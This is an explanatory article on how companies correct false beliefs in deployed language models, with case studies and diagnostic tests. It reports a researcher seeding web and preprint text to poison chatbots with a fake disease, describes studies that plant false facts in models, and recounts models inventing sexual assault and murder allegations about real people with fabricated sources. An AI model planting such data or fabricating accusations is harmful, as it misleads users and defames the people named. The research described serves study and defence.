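# How to correct a false belief in an AI model that is already in wide use

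## What is a systematic false belief, and what could recalling it mean?

A systematic false belief is a specific falsehood that a language model repeats across rewordings of the question and separate conversations. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model computes which words are likely to follow a given text, and the chatbot builds its answer from those predictions. One model can serve millions of people, so the falsehood is repeated each time someone asks the question. A company that discovers such a belief after release can change the model's instructions, give it a source to consult, block the answer, alter the model itself, withdraw it or warn users.

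### Inside the model and around it

The weights of a language model, numbers set during training, determine its answers, and a large model has billions of them. It has no list of facts that someone could correct, the way a programmer finds and rewrites a faulty line in ordinary software. When an answer is wrong, developers do not know which weights to adjust, as Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student, explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023).

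The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the weights get their values. In pre-training, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it its command of language and its general information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model usable. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the weights hold nothing about later events.

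A finished product has several parts besides the weights. A system prompt is text that the company or an application developer places before every conversation to instruct the model. Retrieval means looking up documents, often by web search, and giving them to the model with the question. Filters can block a question or an answer. Companies also offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that customers can keep using after newer ones appear. Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone can download, copy and modify such an open-weight model.

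### Random, retrieved and systematic falsehoods

Many false answers are not systematic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Because the answers differ, there is no single false claim to remove. Errors like this come from facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

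In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two small versions of Meta's Llama 3 a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, and shuffled the order of the options. One version's choice changed with the order, while the other repeatedly picked tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A test that includes each question only once would score the two errors alike, though only the second spreads the same misinformation to everyone.

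Ganesh and colleagues separate the two by computing a question's self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen forms of the prompt get the same answer. They treat a score of 0.8 or more as persistent. How often errors persist depends heavily on the subject. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, several models changed their answer to more than half of the questions when the form of the prompt changed, while their overall accuracy barely moved. On TruthfulQA, where the errors were mostly consistent, models changed their answer to around a fifth of the questions. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and fairly old models, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

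Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead test whether a model can produce the right answer by asking a question in many equivalent wordings, with varied instructions and settings. If any version brings out the correct answer, the model can reach the knowledge, and a simple change of prompt may be enough. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, correcting the error probably requires outside information or retraining. About ten wordings gave nearly the same classification as thirty. Trying more wordings could still overturn a finding that the model can't reach the answer, but not a finding that it can.

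These tests can give conflicting results. A model that gives a different wrong birthday every time never produces the right one, so it completely fails Kim and colleagues' test, but Ganesh and colleagues would classify the error as random. For repairing a released model, consistency in the wrong answer matters more, because a remedy needs a specific false claim to remove. Kim and colleagues call an error that no rewording corrects a "confabulation", but other researchers use that word for random errors.

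The fact that an error repeats also gives some hope of repairing it. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, says that systematic errors share a cause, so one fix resolves many failures, whereas random errors have no single root. But the guide puts the hallucinations of large language models in a separate category from both. Whether a persistent falsehood in a chatbot has one cause therefore has to be established case by case.

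A chatbot can also copy a falsehood from a page it has just retrieved. The error can look systematic because the same search keeps finding the same page. But it may come only from the page, in which case removing the page or switching retrieval off will make it disappear. If it persists with retrieval off, it is in the weights, though it may also be on the page.

### Why "belief" is a disputed word

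"Belief" here describes a model's behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. A model believes a claim if it keeps asserting it and answers related questions as though it were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) uses a similar definition to measure how deeply a model holds a fact.

Not everyone agrees that the word "belief" applies to language models. A system can represent something without believing it, because beliefs are judged by whether they are true, and a false belief is defective for that reason. The easiest argument that models have beliefs is that they correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects this argument as too simple. The argument works only if some state inside a model is the kind of state that is defective when false, and it assumes this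 without showing it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal state would have to satisfy to count as a belief, and leaves open the possibility that no state in a language model satisfies them.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London urged caution about using words like "belief" for a bare model, since it only continues sequences of words. Some readers took this as a claim about what models really are, but Shanahan replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that the point was about how people should use words. On this view, "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can find things out for themselves. A person who wants to know whether a pot is full can walk over, look, and change what they say accordingly, while a simple chatbot cannot. Shanahan thinks the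 word needs less caution as systems gain vision, web access or a robot's body.

Another test of the word "belief" is whether it helps predict what a model will say. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields. In one field, the cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then predicted some of a model's answers from its other answers, using a single number per case to represent its degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. The study covers only yes-or-no unknowns and does not try to settle the philosophical question. But if many answers change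 together, a fix that changes the reply to only one question has probably not removed the belief.

### How a model acquires a false belief

The most obvious cause is false training text. A scanning error created the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which then got into scientific papers. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* explains that a translation slip may have brought the phrase back, because the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot in Persian script. Researchers writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gave several models excerpts from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term but the older GPT-2 did not, which helped the researchers date the contamination. The error was still there in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

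Text that was true when written can also become false. In early 2023, ChatGPT had no record that Rishi Sunak had become the British prime minister, according to Stanford HAI.

A model can make a similar error about an event after its knowledge cutoff, sometimes more emphatically. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it. The version it used, which had a cutoff in September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen." The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid because this time it searched the web. Two days is hardly enough time for retraining, so the weights were presumably as out of date as before, and the false answer depended on whether the chatbot searched.

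Rewards in training can favour an answer regardless of its truth. Kalai and colleagues note that most of the standard tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters have the same effect when they prefer fluent, confident replies. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when automatically checkable rewards teach a model to make claims it cannot support. Its experiments used small models on code, school mathematics and an artificial task, and nobody has yet tested whether the results hold for large models. These incentives explain why a model gives false answers confidently better than they explain which false answers it gives. A reward can instil one particular falsehood only if the grading favours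 that falsehood, as it would if the answer key contained a mistake.

Finally, someone may plant false text where training or web search will pick it up. Bixonimania, a fake disease that chatbots presented as real, is an example.

### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling

Correcting a model means changing its answers while people continue to use it. Withdrawing it means making sure no new users get it. Recalling it means fixing or taking back the copies already in use.

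*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers (the organisations that use it) have it. This definition leaves out repair, which everyday usage includes. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate". The article deals with breaches of the provider's duties and with systemic risk across the Union, so a single false statement would probably have to do a great deal of harm before the Commission used this power.

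Correcting a hosted model, one that runs on the company's own servers, is nearly the same as recalling it, because users never have a copy. Once the company changes the weights or the system prompt, every later answer comes from the changed version. Snapshots are a partial exception. The company could still alter or retire them, but customers choose a snapshot because it stays the same, and a fix made only to the newest version will not reach them.

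With an open-weight model, the company loses this control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that after release a host can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the copy, combine it with other models, build it into another product and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw, with open weights, which spread quickly and irreversibly. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask sites such as Hugging Face to take the old one down, which makes the old one harder to find. But, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt the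 update, and products built on the old weights inherit their flaws.

### The remedies

Mitchell compared the technical options to two ways of helping a student who has learned something false. A teacher can correct what the student believes, or give the student a notebook of corrections to consult when the subject comes up. Fine-tuning, knowledge editing and unlearning are like correcting the belief. Knowledge editing changes a small, chosen part of the weights to change one fact, and unlearning is training meant to make a model lose a particular piece of knowledge. Prompts and added sources work like the notebook. A company can also do a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version and leaves the faulty model unchanged.

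The times below are rough estimates for making the change. They exclude the testing that should follow. Only the pre-training figure comes from a published source, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who can apply it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction in the system prompt | The text before each conversation | The company, or an application developer in its own product | Minutes to hours |
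| Added source for retrieval | The documents that arrive with the question | The company or an application developer | Hours to days |
| Filter | Which answers reach the user | Whoever runs the service | Hours to days |
| Knowledge editing | A small part of the weights | Anyone who holds the weights | Hours to days |
| Fine-tuning or unlearning | The weights, through further training | Anyone who holds the weights; for fine-tuning, also customers to whom the company gives that access | Days to weeks |
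| Pre-training again on corrected text | All the weights | The developer | Weeks or months |
| Rollback or withdrawal | Which version people can use | The company, for models it hosts | Hours to days |
| Telling users | What people believe; the model stays the same | The company, application developers, the press | Hours to days |

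## What have companies done in known cases?

Companies rarely publish what they did about a particular falsehood, so the record is short and uneven. In four of the five cases here, a model presented something false as fact: a disease, a laboratory technique, and crimes that two real people never committed. In the fifth, OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins, which involved no false claim. The case is useful because OpenAI explained how it traced the habit and what it changed, which no company did in the other four cases.

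### Bixonimania

Bixonimania is a made-up eyelid condition that supposedly gives people sore eyes and pink or darkened eyelids when they spend too long in front of screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it in early 2024 to find out whether language models would absorb it and repeat it as health advice.

In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström described how her team planted the fake disease. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, and she expected named researchers at universities to count as credible sources, so her team invented an author and a university. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they then published two posts on the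 blogging site Medium and put two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. The papers contained many warnings that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", the funders include the Galactic Triad, and one paper states that the whole paper is made up.

Within weeks, four chatbots presented the disease as real. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* lists their answers. Microsoft's Copilot described an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search engine, put its frequency at one person in 90,000, and ChatGPT told users which symptoms to look out for. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, others from questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms,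 the chatbot considered conjunctivitis and allergies first, then suggested bixonimania after ruling out the alternatives.

Copilot's answer, among the earliest, most likely drew on blog posts it found through web search. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), an opinion piece, dates the answer to 13 April 2024. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, and the server's record for the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, gives 6 May. If the date for Copilot is right, only the blog posts were online by then, and the older one was about four weeks old, which is too little time to train and release a new model. Models trained later could have learned the name from any of these pages. Nobody seems to have published a test with search switched off, which would show whether the disease ever got into the weights.

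The invented disease also got into the scientific literature when three researchers at a medical institute in Mullana, India, cited the fake work in the journal *Cureus*. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the disease look more credible to the models. *Cureus* retracted the article, by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and notes that the researchers disagree with the decision.

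When *Nature* asked about the experiment in 2026, a Google spokesperson replied that the answers reflected the performance of an earlier model, according to NDTV. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Both replies are about models in general, and neither spokesperson is known to have described a fix aimed at bixonimania or a notice to people who had received the false answer.

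ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about bixonimania in March 2026. It told *Nature* that the disease was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but when asked again a few days later, it presented the disease as real. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist* dates the correct answer to 11 March and adds that ChatGPT still sometimes described a "proposed subtype", while Copilot had moved to calling the disease "not widely recognized". Someone who tested ChatGPT only on 11 March could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem.

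*Nature* published its article on 7 April 2026, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the second paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content". NDTV notes that the chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström revealed the experiment. But by then news articles and a Wikipedia page described the hoax, so any chatbot that searched the web would find the truth. The companies may have done nothing, and a corrected answer under these conditions is weak evidence that a model's weights changed.

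Publishing a correction helps some chatbots answer correctly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about false stories, published articles debunking the stories, and asked again. One Gemini model and xAI's Grok then correctly said that certain images of Earth were AI-generated, but other errors remained.

Withdrawing a source may do less to correct a model. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues had ChatGPT assess the quality of discredited articles, 30 times each. It never mentioned a retraction, the Swiss research magazine Horizons reports, and it rated 190 of the articles at or near the top of the scale. When the researchers asked it about statements long since disproved, it judged them true well over half the time. The researchers submitted the study in October 2024, so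 it mostly describes older models, but it gives no reason to expect that taking down two preprints would correct a model that had already learned from them.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Unlike scanning electron microscopy, "vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. A scanning error created the phrase by joining "vegetative" in one column of a page to "electron" in the next. The pages came from two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, according to Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*.

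People found the phrase by reading papers, not by testing chatbots. A Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed it in a published article and commented on it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum where scientists discuss problems in published work. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for scientific fraud, searched for the phrase and found more examples. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* credits him with the explanation about the columns. Magazinov also guessed that an AI model had learned the phrase and reproduced it in text that was then copied into other papers.

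Snoswell and colleagues later found evidence for the first part of that guess. Besides the results for GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, they examined the probabilities in a version of GPT-3.5 and found the nonsense completion 2.2 times more likely than the next candidate. They consider Common Crawl the most likely source. Their test shows that the error was in the training text, but it doesn't establish a systematic false belief, because a model that has seen a garbled scan of a page may reproduce the garbled words when it sees an excerpt from that page again. Establishing such a belief would require asking the models in several ways whether the technique exists and what it is for.

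Only publishers are known to have corrected anything. Springer Nature retracted the article that the chemist had noticed, citing problems that included nonstandard phrases and compromised peer review. MDPI corrected another article to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the wording because the journal's editor accepted it as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures. Magazinov objected that the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, not vegetative structures, and Elsevier eventually issued a correction. Anyone who wants to remove a false claim from a model may have to settle this kind of argument first, because respectable sources can defend the error.

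OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced a fix for the phrase or a warning about it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every training document that contains the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, including their own. Outside researchers can't easily fix the problem themselves, because Common Crawl runs to millions of gigabytes and most developers keep the details of their training data secret. A program called the Problematic Paper Screener now flags the phrase in new scientific articles, which may keep some of it out of future training text.

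GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are several generations old. The same test would take an afternoon to run on their successors, but no one appears to have published results, so it is unknown whether current models still produce the phrase.

### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in the model's answers asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The staff did not find this especially alarming and did not look into it further.

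Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff checked which conversations they came from. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time. One of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. But the prompt was fixed, so it could not explain why the mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

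The staff therefore examined the model's training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins were also appearing without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, staff measured mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI explains this as a loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and developers reuse some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes goblins more likely still.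 A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the references to goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex's system prompt.

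The company itself told users all this in a post on 29 April 2026. The post includes a command for users who want the goblins back. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. This illustrates how little a prompt patch changes, since the command is only useful if the weights still favour goblins.

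The evidence that these fixes worked is partial. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, so retiring it did not prevent the problem in the next model. OpenAI did not publish counts for Codex before and after the new instruction. It also did not publish a count for a model trained from the start without the faulty reward, which would show whether the repair in training worked.

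A company could use the same steps to trace a false claim. It could look for the products or settings where the claim is most common, check whether any reward favours answers that contain it, and search the fine-tuning data for it. Counting cases would be harder than it was for goblins, because a word search finds nearly every mention of a goblin, but a search for "bixonimania" also finds answers that correctly call it a hoax. A person or another model would have to read each answer and judge what it asserts.

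### Gemma and the senator

In the autumn of 2025, someone asked Google's model Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee. Gemma made up a sexual assault allegation and supported it with links to news articles that did not exist, according to Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025).

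Blackburn's office found the answer while pursuing a similar complaint. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, she had questioned a Google representative about articles fabricated by Gemma that linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. Starbuck was already suing Google. Blackburn then wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and accused the model of defamation.

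To address the problem, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It had done so by 3 November, when the senator responded in a statement from her office, *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that developers could still use Gemma through the API, which lets other companies' programs send questions to the model. Because Gemma is an open-weight model, the removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded. According to Android Authority, Google argued that Gemma was a tool for developers and that nobody should have been using it to look up facts.

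Google's removal of the model from AI Studio closed one way of reaching it. That makes some sense if the problem was a member of the public treating an experimental model as a reference work, but much less if the problem was the claim itself. Senator Marsha Blackburn took the second view. In a reply to her, Google had called such outputs hallucinations that all large language models produce, and argued that the removal was enough to reduce the risk. Her office rejected both points in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

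Google explained the removal in public, but it is not known to have told anyone who had used Gemma that the allegation was false. It also published no test of whether the model still produced the allegation, and nobody has shown how often it did so before. The known question contained the word "rape", and a weak model may invent an accusation to fit such a question about almost any politician. If so, Gemma had a general tendency to fabricate rather than a fixed belief about Blackburn, and deleting this one claim would not have removed that tendency.

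### The complaints by noyb

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond in December 2020, and that he had murdered them, had tried to kill a third son and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Holmen said his greatest fear was that someone might read the answer and believe it.

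The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in March 2025 with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The complaint is based on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data, which requires organisations to keep such data accurate. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, told the news agency AFP that people also have the right to have inaccurate data about them changed (Dawn, 2025). noyb had made a similar complaint in Austria the year before, arguing that OpenAI cannot correct the wrong answers ChatGPT invents.

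The law fits a bank's database of addresses better than a language model, whose weights contain no entry for Holmen that OpenAI could correct. The same difficulty affects a person's right to know what data a company holds about them. As heise online points out, developers rarely reveal their training data, and a chatbot can produce a false statement about someone without having stored it anywhere. The article concludes that a company can only block certain answers and cannot delete the data afterwards. This is technically too strong, because knowledge editing and unlearning do change what a model produces. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept the result as a correction.

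By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web, and with search it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb acknowledged this but maintained that the false information was still in the system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that another noyb lawyer, Kleanthi Sardeli, argued that companies cannot simply hide false information from users while keeping it internally. Users in general got only ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes, which noyb considers far from sufficient.

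Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* put the question to ChatGPT again, got a cautious answer about several people with similar names, and concluded that OpenAI had clearly changed its system. The retest is weak evidence for that, because the story might have been a random error that would not have come back anyway, and web search alone would also explain the new answer. The Decoder could not reproduce the story in ChatGPT or four other chatbots either. noyb said that the story had appeared in other users' accounts, but published no evidence.

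It is uncertain whether ChatGPT ever had a systematic false belief about Holmen, and a few retests can't settle it. If ChatGPT told the murder story in one conversation out of ten, five new conversations would all miss it 59% of the time. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* also notes that Holmen had typed the question among a series of other prompts. Without the full conversation, nobody can tell whether the earlier prompts influenced the answer. Whether the belief was systematic hardly matters for Holmen, since one reader is enough to do harm, but it determines whether OpenAI has a particular claim to remove from the weights.

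Neither the Norwegian nor the Austrian authority is publicly known to have ruled on whether adding web search satisfies the rule on accuracy.

### The cases compared

| Case | What was false | Who found it | What changed | Were users told? | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania | An invented disease | The researcher who planted it | The preprint server withdrew the paper; the companies named no specific fix | No known notice | Contradictory answers in March 2026; better ones after the hoax became news |
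| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | A technique that does not exist | A chemist and a software engineer | Publishers retracted or corrected some papers; no known change to a model | No known notice | None; the phrase survived from GPT-3 to GPT-4o |
| Goblins | Nothing; a verbal habit | Users and OpenAI staff | OpenAI retired a personality, removed a reward, filtered data and added an instruction | Yes, in a detailed post | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking and rose again in GPT-5.5 |
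| Gemma | A sexual assault allegation | The senator it concerned | Google removed the model from AI Studio and kept the API | Google explained the removal; no known correction of the claim | None |
| Holmen | Two murders and an attempted one | The man himself | OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT | Only a general disclaimer | Retests did not reproduce the story, which may never have been repeatable |

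No company in the table is known to have changed a model's weights to remove one false claim. OpenAI did go back to the training process, but only for the goblins. The companies dealt with false claims through web search, newer models or restricted access. These measures are quick and may well have been sensible. But each can stop the false answer from appearing without changing the underlying model, and none of the companies published a test that would show whether the model itself had been corrected.

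People outside the company uncovered every false claim, and two of them found it only because it was about them. When OpenAI investigated the goblins, it could count a word across all of ChatGPT's traffic and inspect its own rewards and training data. But journalists and complainants could only ask the chatbot again.

The table can't show how often companies succeed, because these cases are known only because a researcher, a senator, a privacy group or the company itself chose to publicise them. If a developer has quietly found a false belief, retrained the model and confirmed the result, the repair would not be in the public record.

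## How can a lab tell whether a model holds the belief, and where it came from?

A company can see what a remedy changed by running the same tests before and after it. Some tests need only the chatbot, while others need the weights or the training data. The results also narrow down where the false belief came from, and so which remedies might remove it.

### Asking again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers in different conversations. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine Qwen and Llama models trivia and science questions, taking each model's most probable answer to each question and 15 more drawn at random. They called an error self-consistent when all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent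 errors, and sometimes slightly more. The models were released in 2024, but the results give little reason to assume that a better model no longer repeats a particular falsehood.

Agreement between a model's answers is also poor evidence that they are true. One common way to detect made-up answers is to sample several answers to the same question and look for disagreement. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this method scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 on errors that stayed consistent, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

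Many chatbots can reason in writing before they answer, and this makes their errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. With reasoning on, the models were wrong less often, but two wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Althoubi used mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams, so the effect may differ for a claim about a disease. A lab should still test both modes, since an error that looks random in one may look consistent in the other.

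*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that when two models have similar medical knowledge, the more self-consistent one tends to be more prone to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept did not predict where it would make mistakes, so a lab can't find a model's errors by looking for the subjects on which it is most consistent.

Rewording the question shows whether the falsehood depends on particular words. The lab should also set tasks that never mention the claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose, while the posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. They trained the model three times and each time gave it 12 requests,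 such as writing a summary or a public briefing. The model stated the arson arrests as fact in 15 of the 36 answers, 13 of which were to requests that did not mention arson. After training on neutral text, it did so in 1 of 36.

A lab can also test the model in other languages. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in a model using only English documents, and the model repeated them just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A model that had the claims in its system prompt did the same. A falsehood that a model repeats across languages is therefore not tied to English wording, but it could come from either the weights or the prompt. If it appears in only one language, the source is more likely to be text in that language.

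### Switching parts of the product off

The company can check whether the belief comes from the model's weights or from another part of the product by repeating its questions with retrieval on and off, with and without the system prompt, and on older and newer snapshots. Outsiders can do some of this through an API, though they can't always remove every instruction.

The model's explanation of its answer can also help show where a belief came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Not mentioning the prompt is weaker evidence, because the researchers then trained versions of the model that cited the prompt much less often.

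The readings in this table are inferences from how the products work, and a falsehood can have several sources at once.

| Result | Likely source | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer differs between conversations | Guessing, with no single false claim to remove | Too few repetitions |
| The falsehood disappears with retrieval off | A retrieved page | Without sources the model may decline to answer, which hides what is in the weights |
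| The falsehood appears only with retrieval off | The weights; retrieval covers it up | Retrieval may fail on other wordings |
| The falsehood disappears without the system prompt | An instruction or false statement in the prompt | The prompt may only strengthen a habit in the weights, as with OpenAI's goblins |
| The falsehood persists with both off | The weights | Instructions that the tester could not see or remove |
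| The falsehood starts with one snapshot | Text or rewards that the company added for that version | The system prompt may have changed at the same time |
| The falsehood occurs in every snapshot | Training text that the versions share | A newer version may have learned it from an older one's answers |
| Other companies' models repeat the falsehood | Public text | Models can learn from one another's output |

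### Errors that different companies' models share

A company can't rely on its competitors' models to check a doubtful claim, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. In one test, each question had three wrong options, so when both models were wrong, they would agree a third of the time by chance. The tested models agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

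Majority votes also fail when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Tan and colleagues report a much lower rate of shared errors, but they measured it differently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That figure includes questions that Llama got right or answered erratically, and the models had to write their own answers. The 87% leaves out every model that answered correctly, and all the models saw the same tempting wrong options. So another company's model may well not hold the false belief,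 but if it is wrong too, it may easily be wrong in the same way.

If several companies' models repeat a claim, the source is probably public text, as with "vegetative electron microscopy". A repair by one company would then leave the falsehood in the other companies' models. If only one company's models make the claim, that company should probably look first at its own fine-tuning data and rewards.

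### Measuring how deep the belief goes

A model can repeat a claim when asked about it without using it for anything else. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues proposed a way to measure belief depth, which is how far a claim shapes a model's related answers, holds up when challenged, and is represented inside the model like other things it has learned. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

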